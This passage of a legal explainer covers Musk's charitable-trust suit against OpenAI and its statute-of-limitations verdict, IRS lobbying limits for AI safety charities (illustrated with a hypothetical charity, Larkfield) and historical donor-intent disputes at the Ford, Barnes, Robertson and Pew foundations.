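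Musk sued in August 2024 and later asked Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from restructuring while the case went on. She refused in March 2025. She called the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up" on the evidence so far, which was not enough for an emergency order. But Fortune reported that she was inclined to block the plan if Musk could prove the trust existed, and she offered him an early trial.

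### The ruling before trial

OpenAI then asked for judgment without a trial, which Gonzalez Rogers also refused on January 15, 2026. At this stage a judge has to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the party opposing the motion, so she decided only that Musk had a case to try.

The judge in Musk's suit against OpenAI held that he could sue both as the settlor of the alleged trust and as someone with a special interest in it. OpenAI, which is incorporated in Delaware, argued that California's statute on who may sue did not apply to it. The judge disagreed because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and did most of its work there. Donors may therefore be able to sue a safety organization with offices in California under that state's law, wherever the organization is incorporated.

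OpenAI next argued that Musk had no stake in what happened to his money after he gave it, an argument that matters to many donors in AI safety. A federal court can hear a claim only from someone with a concrete stake. Musk had given through intermediaries, first YC.org, which was OpenAI's fiscal sponsor until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. His agreements with these sponsors said that he no longer controlled the money once he had paid it in.

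OpenAI relied on a federal appeals decision about Philip Pinkert, who had sued the sponsor of his donor-advised fund for charging excessive fees. Pinkert lost because he had kept no right to advise on the money that paid those fees. Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's situation was different. He was suing the charity that received the grants, not the sponsor, and he had used his right to advise by recommending those grants, which the sponsors then made. She added that ruling otherwise would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

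This helps donors who use such funds, but it answers only part of the objection. Because the sponsor owns the money, a charity can argue that the sponsor is the real donor and that only the sponsor's terms count. Suppose a donor emailed Larkfield to say her money was for interpretability, but the sponsor's letter with the check described it as general support. She might be allowed to sue but still lose, because the restriction was never part of the grant.

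OpenAI also argued that Musk had given money for its general purposes, which does not create a trust, and that his supposed terms only described what OpenAI already was. Gonzalez Rogers answered that a donor does not have to ask for something beyond the charity's existing mission. She relied on the Restatement's medical research example, because research is already a normal part of such a hospital's work. Whether Musk had attached the two terms was a question for trial.

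The comparison is imperfect because a hospital also treats patients and trains doctors, so a gift for research restricts the money to one of several uses, while every dollar OpenAI spent in 2016 was a nonprofit's dollar. But the principle makes sense for an organization that later changes. In 2022 a gift to Larkfield "for alignment research" would have looked almost the same as a gift for its general work, because it did little else. The wording became important only when Larkfield stopped doing mostly research. If a donor can make openness a binding term, there is no obvious reason she couldn't do the same with research, since both are ways of pursuing a broader goal.

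The last issue was whether Musk had sued in time. California allows three years to sue for fraud, and Musk had two years for his claim of unjust enrichment, that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. These periods can start when the person discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it, even if it happened earlier. OpenAI said that Musk had known enough for the periods to start by 2017, when by his own testimony he began to suspect that he was being "swindled," or by 2019 at the latest. Musk said that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have known how far it had gone until 2023. Gonzalez Rogers found evidence on both sides and left the question to a jury.

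### A verdict about timing

Musk dropped his fraud claims at his own request just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026). In his filing, he said he wanted to streamline the case and focus on OpenAI's charitable mission (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI*, 2026). The remaining claims were for breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and Microsoft's alleged assistance with the breach.

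Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI were still arguing about standing after the trial began. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether OpenAI had "solicited" Musk's donations. This mattered because he argued that a statute gave solicited donors a right to sue. It is strange to describe a co-founder as a solicited donor, and the argument would fit an ordinary donor who gave through Larkfield's website much better.

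In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that no testimony or evidence showed any restrictions on Musk's gifts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. She reminded them that Musk had taken part in many discussions about creating a for-profit subsidiary. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos.

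The jury did not reach the merits of Musk's claims. After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to answer the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). They found that Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three years before he sued. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once, saying that substantial evidence supported it (The Decoder, 2026).

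The deadlines for the other claims were August 5, 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 14, 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, according to The American Bazaar. The jury found that Musk had missed those as well. The jurors did not have to say which of several events should have alerted him.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk demands a commitment to the nonprofit, and Altman reassures him. |
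| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary. Musk does not reply. |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary. |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces that it will invest $1 billion. |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes publicly that Microsoft has essentially captured OpenAI. |
| August 5, 2021 | The three-year limit reaches back to this date. |
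| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion. |
| August 5, 2024 | Musk sues. |

Musk's public complaint in September 2020 looks especially damaging because he made it almost a year before the cut-off. Musk could answer that when OpenAI announced the subsidiary, Altman told him investors knew they "should never expect a profit." There is no sign that Altman told him the cap on profits was above $250 billion or that nearly everything of value had left the nonprofit. Musk's lawyers argued that the breach was not complete, or that he at least did not know of it, until the 2023 investment removed the caps. The argument was reasonable, but the jury unanimously rejected it.

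The two sides disagree about what the verdict means. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, told reporters that the decision was substantive because Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Molo correctly said that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust." The court did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether he attached the two terms or whether OpenAI broke them. Gonzalez Rogers's rulings on donors' standing and donor-advised funds remain useful to other donors, but no other judge has to follow them.

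Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. He may find it difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers warned that the timing was a question of fact (Fortune, 2026). His lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). The lawsuit also includes antitrust claims that the court had set aside. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported that Musk won an order in July that could lead to a hearing on them. The antitrust claims could delay a ruling on the charitable trust, because federal appeals normally wait until a court has dealt with every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on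 some of them.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI had meanwhile completed its restructuring, after negotiating with two attorneys general. Kathy Jennings of Delaware was involved because OpenAI is incorporated there, and Rob Bonta of California because its assets and main office are in his state. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talking to both offices, and in October both attorneys general announced they would not oppose the revised plan.

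Under the terms the attorneys general obtained, OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them. The company must pursue the nonprofit's mission, and on questions of safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of an AI model, and OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes. The nonprofit also owns about a quarter of the company.

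No donor has won anything comparable from OpenAI. But when the deal took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so critics can argue that the nonprofit's control is less independent than it looks. The attorneys general required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who doesn't sit on the company's board.

The attorneys general were also protecting the charity's purpose rather than Musk's terms. They kept a nonprofit in charge, which is part of what Musk says he was promised, but they did not require OpenAI to make its models open source. A public official has no particular reason to care about a term that mattered to one donor. Gonzalez Rogers kept Delaware's letter of non-objection out of Musk's trial because neither side had called anyone from the attorneys general's offices to explain it.

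Jennings and Bonta could get this much because OpenAI wanted to restructure and could not safely do so while they objected. An attorney general would have less power over Larkfield because there is no transaction to hold up. Its directors can move staff from research to advocacy without changing its articles, selling its assets or asking anyone's permission. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* rightly argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofits' duties. But a donor may be the only person who will act when the attorney general lacks the time and leverage to do so.

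### When a charity changes slowly

Larkfield moved 18 researchers at once, so the change was obvious. Suppose it had instead moved one every two months, and money from the interpretability grant had followed them to the policy office. The last researcher would have moved 34 months after the first. A donor who noticed the first transfer but waited until the last to be sure where Larkfield was heading would have two months left to sue under a three-year limit, if a court decided that the first transfer should have alerted her. She might argue that each misspent payment was a new breach with its own three-year limit, but relying on that argument would be risky.

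She would also have good reasons to wait. One transfer is weak evidence, and Larkfield's managers might honestly tell her that research was still their priority. Suing early would probably end the relationship and cost more than the money at stake. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk complained that the verdict rewards anyone who can keep a breach quiet for a few years. He has a point, although the time limit for suing may not start to run if the charity hides its conduct so well that a reasonable donor would not discover it. The more common danger is that a charity discloses each step but never announces the overall change.

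Time limits also protect charities that have done nothing wrong. Old claims are harder to defend because staff leave and emails disappear, and a board cannot plan if donors may object to a strategy that has been widely known for ten years. Without a deadline, donors would be tempted to wait and see whether a new plan succeeded before deciding whether to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a claim over charitable assets, so a donor who has missed her own deadline can still take her evidence to that office.

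A public announcement makes it much clearer when a donor's time to bring a claim runs out. MIRI published its new strategy in January 2024. If MIRI spent a donor's restricted gift on that strategy, a three-year limit counted from the announcement would run out in January 2027. The change at the Future of Life Institute has no such date. If Buterin had had a claim under a three-year limit, and a court had counted from the institute's open letter of March 2023, his time would have been running out when he published his objections in March 2026. His earlier private complaints would have made it hard for him to argue that he hadn't known about the change.

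Neither a private complaint nor a friendly reply normally pauses the time limit for suing. Larkfield's donor would do better to ask in writing how much of her grant remains and what the rest paid for. If the answer worries her but she doesn't want to sue, she can ask Larkfield to sign a tolling agreement, which suspends the time limit while they talk. Larkfield would have a reason to sign, because otherwise she might have to sue at once to protect her claim.

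## How much advocacy may a research charity do?

Larkfield's directors also have to satisfy the IRS. Larkfield is a charity exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts to it, but it may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not campaign in elections at all. These limits apply even to money that no donor restricted. Most of what people call advocacy isn't lobbying in the legal sense, though, so the limits rule out less than many donors might assume.

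### What counts as lobbying

Lobbying means trying to influence legislation. The most precise definitions are in the federal regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR). A message to a legislator is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public is normally grassroots lobbying only if it also encourages people to act, for example by giving them a senator's phone number. In the table, Larkfield is interested in an imaginary bill that would require a license to train very large AI models.

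| Activity | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Public education | A video about how an AI system might escape human control | Not lobbying |
| Policy analysis | A report that sets out the case for and against the bill and concludes that Congress should pass it | Not lobbying if it is full and fair and doesn't tell readers to contact legislators |
| Direct lobbying | A meeting at which Larkfield asks a senator's staff to support the bill | Allowed up to a limit |
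| Grassroots lobbying | An email asking supporters to call their senators about the bill | Allowed up to a lower limit |
| Election campaigning | An advertisement urging people to vote for a candidate who supports the bill | Banned |

Lobbying can be about research. One *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed with Congress, lists federal funding for alignment research alongside the AI Risk Evaluation Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

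Much of Larkfield's new work would not meet the definition of lobbying. Its press team can warn the public about AI and argue that governments should act, as long as it doesn't discuss the merits of a specific proposal or tell people to contact officials about one. Its policy office can suggest detailed rules to a federal agency, because agencies are not legislative bodies. It can also try to persuade AI companies to change their practices. Answering a congressional committee's written request for technical advice is not lobbying, but volunteering testimony against a bill is.

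Policy analysis can advocate a position without counting as lobbying. The regulation gives the example of a study that finds a pesticide extremely harmful, endorses a Senate bill to ban it and names undecided senators on the committee. The study is not lobbying, because it presents the facts fairly and leaves readers to decide what to do. It would be lobbying if it ended by telling readers to write to those senators. Research can also become lobbying because of how a charity later uses it. If Larkfield mailed its licensing report to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact Congress, up to six months of the report's earlier costs could count as grassroots lobbying. Larkfield can avoid this by first distributing the report widely without the letter.

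"Specific legislation" includes proposals that nobody has introduced yet, so Larkfield could be lobbying if it asked readers to get their own state to copy another state's AI law. Urging people to vote for a ballot measure counts as direct lobbying because the voters are acting as the legislature. A paid advertisement that supports a highly publicized bill in the two weeks before a vote can count as grassroots lobbying even if it doesn't ask anyone to call a senator.

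The rule on treaties matters most to MIRI, whose first objective is an international halt. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent becomes "legislation" when the president's representative begins to negotiate it. Until then, arguing for such a treaty is generally not lobbying, although asking Congress to pass a resolution in favor of one would be. The start of negotiations would therefore bring MIRI closer to its objective but also tighten the limits on its advocacy.

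### How much lobbying is allowed

By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. The law doesn't set a percentage, so a charity can't be sure how close it is to the limit. A charity that loses its exemption for lobbying too much can owe a tax of 5 percent of what it spent on lobbying that year, according to the IRS. Managers who agreed to the spending, knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption, can owe another 5 percent.

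Most charities can replace this test with a spending limit by making a 501(h) election. To do so, a charity files a one-page form, which it can do at any time (Political Law Briefing, 2026). The limit depends on the charity's exempt-purpose spending, roughly what it spends in a year on its charitable work, including lobbying. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the current formula.

| Exempt-purpose spending | Yearly lobbying limit |
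|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount over $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

Suppose Larkfield spends $8 million a year. That is $6.5 million over the $1.5 million threshold, and 5 percent of the excess is $325,000. Adding the base of $225,000 gives a limit of $550,000. Larkfield could spend all of this on direct lobbying, but at most a quarter of it, or $137,500, on grassroots lobbying.

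If each of the 18 people Larkfield moved to policy and communication costs $300,000 a year, the group costs $5.4 million. They could spend only about a tenth of their time on lobbying. A national advertising campaign asking viewers to call Congress would exceed the limit. Unpaid volunteers could do more lobbying, because the election counts only what the charity spends, but training them to collect signatures for a bill would use some of the limit.

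A charity that exceeds the limit in one year owes a tax but does not automatically lose its exemption. If Larkfield spent $700,000 on direct lobbying, it would owe 25 percent of the $150,000 over its limit, or $37,500. It would risk its exemption if its lobbying over four years exceeded 150 percent of its combined limits for those years. With a steady budget of $8 million, it would have to average more than $825,000 a year to exceed that threshold. A separate 150 percent ceiling applies to grassroots lobbying.

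The formula lets large charities spend a smaller share of their budgets on lobbying. The limit reaches its $1 million ceiling at $17 million of spending. A charity that spent $46.2 million, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2025, could use only about 2 percent of its budget for lobbying under the election. Such a charity might therefore prefer the vaguer default test.

MIRI has made the election, and its tax return for 2024 shows that a charity can turn to advocacy while spending little on what counts as lobbying. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists $6,508,698 of exempt-purpose spending, which set its lobbying limit at $475,435. In that year, when it announced that policy and communication came first, MIRI spent $56,933 on lobbying, all of it direct. This was 12 percent of its limit and less than 1 percent of its exempt-purpose spending. In an earlier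 year it had spent $232,701 on lobbying, a little over half of that year's limit.

In 2024, MIRI's communications staff told Roko, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, that MIRI's tax status limited its work in Washington, but the spending limit allowed plenty of such work that year. Tax law gives little support to a donor who objects to MIRI's new strategy, since a charity can replace most of its research with public campaigning and stay well within the rules.

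### What foundations can pay for

Private foundations face stricter rules than the charities they fund. They cannot make the 501(h) election, and they must pay a tax on money they spend on lobbying. A foundation that wants to lobby more freely can become a public charity, as the Pew Charitable Trusts did. Otherwise, it can support charities that lobby, as long as it doesn't earmark its grants for lobbying.

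The simplest way for a foundation to fund a charity that lobbies is through general support. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* explains that the foundation normally owes no tax if the charity later spends an unearmarked grant on lobbying, even if the charity said beforehand that it does some lobbying.

A foundation can also fund a specific project that includes lobbying. The IRS's *Specific project grants* limits the foundation's grants for the project in any year to the project's non-lobbying budget for that year. Alliance for Justice's *Grants and Lobbying What Funders Need Grantees to Know* (2024) adds that the foundation must review the budget first. If Larkfield planned a $200,000 project with $20,000 for lobbying, a foundation could give up to $180,000. An IRS letter says that a foundation need not concern itself with the project's other funders.

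These rules are one reason a charity can't simply switch a research grant to lobbying. Suppose a foundation has promised Larkfield $3 million for interpretability research, in three yearly payments, and has made the first. Larkfield asks to use the other $2 million on its campaign for the licensing bill. Even if the foundation likes the bill, agreeing that the money would pay for lobbying would earmark the grant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), even an oral agreement counts as earmarking.

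The foundation could instead let Larkfield use the money for policy analysis and public education, or turn the remaining payments into general support. With general support, Larkfield's directors could decide for themselves whether to spend some of the money on lobbying. But a grant labeled "general support" would still be earmarked if both sides had privately agreed that it was for the campaign.

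A foundation that pays a grant in installments also can't keep relying on the charity's budget once it has good reason to disbelieve it. The regulation describes a three-year project with a budget of $100,000 a year, half of it for lobbying. A foundation pays $40,000 in the first year, then discovers that the charity spent $90,000 of that year's budget on lobbying. The first payment isn't taxed, because the foundation had no reason to doubt the budget when it paid. If it pays another $40,000 and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, only $10,000 of the second payment is exempt from the tax.

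None of this guarantees that the research gets done. In another of the regulation's examples, a university uses part of a pesticide research grant to send someone to testify about a bill. The foundation owes no tax, because it earmarked nothing for lobbying and the budget showed none. The tax rule covers only whether the foundation was paying for lobbying. Whether the university broke the terms of the grant depends on the gift instrument.

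A foundation can require a binding promise that its grant will not pay for lobbying, although the rules don't demand one. But if the grant has no other restriction, Larkfield could still spend it on other campaigning, such as a documentary, a book tour or a report to regulators. A funder who wants to fund only research has to restrict the grant to that purpose.

### Separate organizations for lobbying

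A charity that wants to lobby more than its limit allows can work with a 501(c)(4) organization, a nonprofit that promotes social welfare and may lobby without limit for that purpose. Donors can't take a charitable deduction for gifts to it. Steptoe's *The State of Play for 501(c)(4)s* explains that these organizations can also endorse candidates, but can lose their exemption if they do too much political work. Tax law, by contrast, bars charities from political campaigns altogether, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) notes.

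Several AI safety groups use this structure. The Center for AI Safety (2025) is a 501(c)(3), while the CAIS Action Fund, which promotes policies on issues such as the security of AI chips, is a 501(c)(4). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* describes how the group lobbies for specific bills while its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, does policy research and education. At Humans in Control (2026), which wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election, the charity trains volunteers and gives public presentations, and the 501(c)(4) pays for work with candidates that the charity can't legally fund.

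Other groups are closer to election politics. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that wants stronger oversight of AI, is tied to three political action committees, which raise money for elections. One supports Republicans, one supports Democrats and one is bipartisan. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million came from the AI company Anthropic.

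The charity must not subsidize its 501(c)(4) affiliate. The two can share staff, offices and directors, but Alliance for Justice's *Sample Agreement* advises that the affiliate must pay at least its full share of the costs, generally within 30 to 60 days. If a Larkfield employee spent two days a week working for an affiliate, the affiliate would have to pay 40 percent of her salary and a fair share of her office costs. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Affiliated Organizations* warns that without a written agreement, the affiliate's activities may count as the charity's own, which could endanger the charity's tax exemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its sister charity have a formal resource-sharing agreement, and each uses the donations it receives only for its own work.

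Audited accounts can show some of these arrangements. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 lists payroll and other costs that the institute had paid for related organizations and had not yet been repaid. Future of Life Action and Research owed it $2,883 at year-end. The accounts don't give that organization's tax status, but a charity and its 501(c)(4) affiliate would record shared costs the same way.

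This structure gives donors more say than a change of strategy inside one charity. Larkfield could not get around its own lobbying limit by using the $6 million it already holds to pay for an affiliate's lobbying. The affiliate would have to raise new money from people who knew what it was for, and donors who preferred research could keep giving to the charity. But the affiliate could still use the charity's published research in its campaigns, so a donor who funded an interpretability paper might see it quoted in an advertisement for a bill she opposes.

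### Charities in England and Wales

Charities in England and Wales have no spending limit like the one in section 501(h). Under guidance from the Charity Commission, their regulator, a charity may campaign to change the law if this supports its charitable purpose. It can put most or even all of its resources into political activity for a time, but this must not become the reason it exists. It may never support a political party or candidate. Election law adds rules on registration and spending for some campaigns.

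An English version of Larkfield could therefore move all 18 researchers to lobbying for a bill, if its trustees had good reason to think this was the best way to reduce the risk from AI. It would still have to spend its interpretability grant on interpretability.

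## What happened to older foundations that left their founders' aims?

People who warn about mission drift usually cite a few large American institutions, above all the Ford Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, whose histories are more mixed than the warnings suggest. The founders' instructions ranged from precise to almost nonexistent. Their successors sometimes changed the purpose and sometimes kept it but changed the method. In other cases, the main change was in the trustees' politics.

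### Henry Ford II and the Ford Foundation

Edsel Ford, then president of the Ford Motor Company, created the Ford Foundation in January 1936 with a block of company stock. Cutlip cites a historian who thought a recent rise in inheritance and profits taxes influenced the decision. The founding statement, as quoted in Automotive History's *May 8, 1956*, gave the foundation's aims as "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare," which cover nearly everything a charity can legally do.

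Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, became the foundation's president in 1943, when his father died. He appointed the committee that wrote the Gaither Report, which set out what the foundation would work on, and he helped recruit trustees from outside the family. He later regretted losing control. "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board," he said in a 1973 interview, although he still thought the report was good.

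Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in December 1976. In his letter to the other trustees, which Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* quotes, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and suggested that many people in philanthropy had forgotten this. He also thought it was tackling too many problems for its reduced income, and he disliked some of its programs, such as its support for public interest law firms. The New York Times put the complaint about capitalism on its front page. According to Stars and Stripes (1977), the letter had no lasting effect inside the foundation, and many officers said he should have stayed to change things if he felt so strongly. No Ford sat on the board again until his grandson, Henry Ford III, joined in 2019. The foundation now says the estrangement hurt its reputation.

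*Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation* (Fleishman, 2018) argues that the Ford Foundation could not have departed from donor intent, because no donor had ever set any down in concrete terms. The trustees broke no written instruction, but a donor can have intentions without writing them down. Edsel Ford may well have expected his foundation to share his general outlook, though nobody can now check. Henry Ford II's criticism of the foundation doesn't settle the question, because he was an heir rather than the founder and had done more than anyone to shape the foundation.

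Adam Meyerson, a former president of Philanthropy Roundtable, called the case "donor neglect," which seems a fairer description than betrayal. The foundation's stated purpose never changed, but its staff and trustees came to hold different politics from Ford's and chose programs accordingly. Even his letter didn't settle what he wanted. In 2015 the foundation's president, Darren Walker, cited the "creature of capitalism" line to support a new focus on inequality, arguing that the foundation owed it to capitalism to correct the system's excesses.

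### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes, a doctor who had made a fortune from an antiseptic, put his wishes for his foundation in writing. He set it up in 1922 in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, to promote education and the appreciation of art. It was a school, and during his lifetime he usually admitted only its students to see his collection, which eventually included 181 Renoirs and 69 Cézannes. He hung paintings beside tools and other objects to teach students to notice similarities of form.

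Barnes's trust document, quoted in Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered*, required that the paintings "remain in exactly the places they are" after he and his wife died. Barnes also banned new buildings on the property. Another clause, printed in ArtsJournal's *Albert Barnes' Shaken Foundation* (2023), prohibited loans and sales of his pictures. But he wanted ordinary working people to have free access to the gallery on public days after the couple's deaths, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Importance of Place* (2006). If it became impossible to run the trust as he had planned, its property was to support a similar purpose at an existing institution in Philadelphia or its suburbs.

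Barnes died in 1951, and the foundation used up its endowment over the next fifty years. Goldman blames the limits Barnes had put on investments and the cost of constant litigation. A court let the foundation send some paintings on a world tour from 1993 to 1995, which raised about $16 million, but the foundation then fought expensive legal battles with its neighbors and the township over zoning and parking. In 2002 its trustees asked a court to let them move the gallery to downtown Philadelphia. Three foundations, including Pew, had offered to help raise $150 million on condition that the gallery moved and the board grew from five to 15 trustees.

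Judge Stanley Ott approved the larger board in January 2004 and the move that December, under the doctrine of equitable deviation. He found the plan was the "least drastic modification necessary to preserve the organization." Lincoln University, a historically Black university that nominated most of the trustees, objected at first because it would lose influence over the board. It dropped its objection after the governor negotiated a compromise and promised it more state money, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004). That left three art students to argue against the move. They and their lawyers spent about $30,000, while the foundation spent at least $1.5 million.

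The attorney general should have tested the trustees' case but supported it before the hearings began. Judge Ott complained that the attorney general's office "merely sat as second chair" to the foundation's lawyers. In 2008 he refused to reopen the case because neither the county nor the Friends of the Barnes had standing (ArtsJournal, *Judge Ott Declines to Reopen Barnes Case; Appeal Still Possible*, 2008). He refused again in 2011 (Los Angeles Times, *Barnes Foundation's disputed relocation is upheld by judge*, 2011). The new gallery opened in 2012 with replicas of the old rooms. In 2023 the court also relaxed the ban on loans, and the Barnes Foundation (2023) promised to lend only a few paintings at a time and to keep Barnes's arrangements.

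The trustees could say that they had kept the purpose and changed only the method. They expected more than 200,000 people a year to see the art downtown, compared with about 60,000 in Lower Merion. But Barnes taught through the arrangement and the setting, so it is hard to separate his purpose from his method. Lee Rosenbaum, a critic who covers the case for ArtsJournal, called the new building "counterfeit." Under the legal rule Pennsylvania had adopted, a court could not allow a move if staying on the original land was essential to the donor's purpose. Goldman openly favored the move but concluded that the state's courts were applying the rule more loosely than its wording allowed.

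Goldman also noticed that the trustees probably would not have asked to move if the rescuers had offered the money without that condition. The new donors' terms helped create the necessity that justified overriding the old donor's terms. A museum studies professor, speaking to the Inquirer, asked whether the foundation had simply replaced one donor's wishes with promises to others. A safety organization could face the same problem if a large funder would rescue it only if it closed a program that earlier donors had paid for.

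### The Robertson family and Princeton

Marie Robertson, whose grandfather had founded the A&P supermarket chain, gave $35 million in 1961 to create the Robertson Foundation, which existed only to support the graduate program of Princeton University's Woodrow Wilson School. Her husband, Charles, a Princeton graduate, chaired the foundation's board for its first twenty years. The university appointed four of the seven trustees because tax law required the university to control the foundation, and the family chose the other three.

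According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Interpretations of Robertson Gift Agreement Differ* (2007), the founding certificate began with a very broad objective, "to strengthen the government of the United States" and its ability to defend freedom. It then described a graduate school where people "may prepare themselves for careers in government service," with particular emphasis on international relations.

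The board had its first disputed vote in 2002, over a plan to have professionals manage its investments instead of volunteers. Charles and Marie's son William, one of those volunteers, strongly opposed a proposal to hire the university's investment company. He and other relatives sued that July. They alleged that Princeton had spent $22 million on buildings without the board's approval and had not taken seriously the goal of preparing students to work in the federal government. They wanted to move all the money to another institution.

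In *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008), Princeton University replied that its school led the country's public affairs schools in placing graduates in government and nonprofit jobs. But this claim combines the two kinds of job, so it doesn't address the family's complaint that too few students were going into government. The certificate doesn't clearly settle whether that complaint was justified either. A school can prepare students for government careers even if many of them choose other work, though if enough of them do, a judge might reasonably ask whether it is still preparing them for government.

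The two sides settled in December 2008, about six weeks before the trial, so nobody found out what a judge would have decided. Ollwerther gives the terms in *Robertson lawsuit settled*. The foundation held more than $900 million in June 2008, and people assumed it still had at least $700 million after the financial crash. The payments in the table came out of that money.

| Purpose of the payment | Amount |
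|---|---|
| Repaying a Robertson family charity for the family's legal costs | $40 million |
| A new family-run foundation to prepare students for government careers | $50 million, plus about $10 million in interest |
| Princeton's legal costs that insurance did not cover | About $25 million |
| Total | About $125 million |

Just over half of the $125 million went to legal costs. The two sides' lawyers and experts cost more than $80 million, including about $16 million that Princeton's insurer paid. The total was more than twice the original gift, before adjusting for inflation. The family charity that financed the lawsuit shrank from about $50 million to less than $20 million during the case.

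The Robertson Foundation closed, and the rest of its money went into a Princeton fund with the same purpose "as understood and interpreted by Princeton," according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Why the University settled*. William Robertson got a new foundation devoted to government service, and Princeton no longer had to answer to his family. Both sides claimed to have protected his parents' intentions.

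This dispute was about whether a program served its written purpose, and neither party was the donor. Princeton's president, Shirley Tilghman, said the shared board had worked well while Charles Robertson was alive to explain what he wanted, and that William then began to "reinterpret" his father's intent. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but an heir can misread a donor as easily as a university can, and the heirs were also fighting for control of the money. Goodwin's *Ask Not What Your Charity Can Do for You* uses the case to discuss a broader objection to donor control, that wealthy people can use restricted gifts to advance their own beliefs long after society has changed.

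### The Pew trusts

Two sons and two daughters of Joseph Pew, the founder of the Sun Oil Company, created seven trusts between 1948 and 1979. One of the sons, J. Howard Pew, left the clearest instructions. He set up the Freedom Trust in 1957 to teach Americans about "the evils of bureaucracy" and the need for limited government, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *J. Howard Pew*. While he led the trusts, they supported the evangelist Billy Graham, the magazine *Christianity Today*, several Christian colleges, and higher education for Black Americans, according to the encyclopedia entry *Pew Memorial Trust*.

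After J. Howard Pew died in 1971, the Pew trusts moved into subjects such as the environment and public policy. InfluenceWatch quotes a 1996 newspaper investigation that found they were no longer an inward-looking conservative family affair and had become "a full-blown bureaucracy" seeking to influence government. Pew would surely have disliked that description. Yet the family had not lost the trusts to outsiders, as Pew relatives still held a majority on the governing board in 2003 and one chaired it.

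The case that the trusts abandoned their purpose is strongest for the Freedom Trust, because J. Howard Pew gave it such a specific mandate. But that mandate applied to only one of the seven trusts. Pew left the Freedom Trust nearly all of his remaining $100 million, when the other trusts held about $900 million. His brother and sisters had given much of that $900 million, and his mandate doesn't show what they wanted done with it.

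In 2003 the trusts got permission from the IRS and two Pennsylvania courts to turn Pew from a private foundation into a public charity, starting on January 1, 2004. A public charity normally has to get its money from a range of donors. Pew got almost all its money from one family, but the IRS counted each of the seven trusts as a separate donor. Pew also promised to raise money from others and to add trustees from outside the family. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found only one other sizable foundation that had made the same change (*Big Change Afoot at Pew Trusts*, 2003).

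As a charity, Pew could raise money for other organizations more easily and run its own programs, including the policy research centers it had been supporting through grants. It no longer had to pay the annual tax on foundations' investment income or give away at least 5 percent of its assets each year, although it promised to keep giving away that much. It could also lobby, but the 501(h) ceiling of $1 million would have been about half of 1 percent of the roughly $200 million a year that Pew expected to receive from the trusts. Education Week (2003) reported that Pew would be able to spend up to 20 percent of its budget on lobbying, which was misleading for such a large organization.

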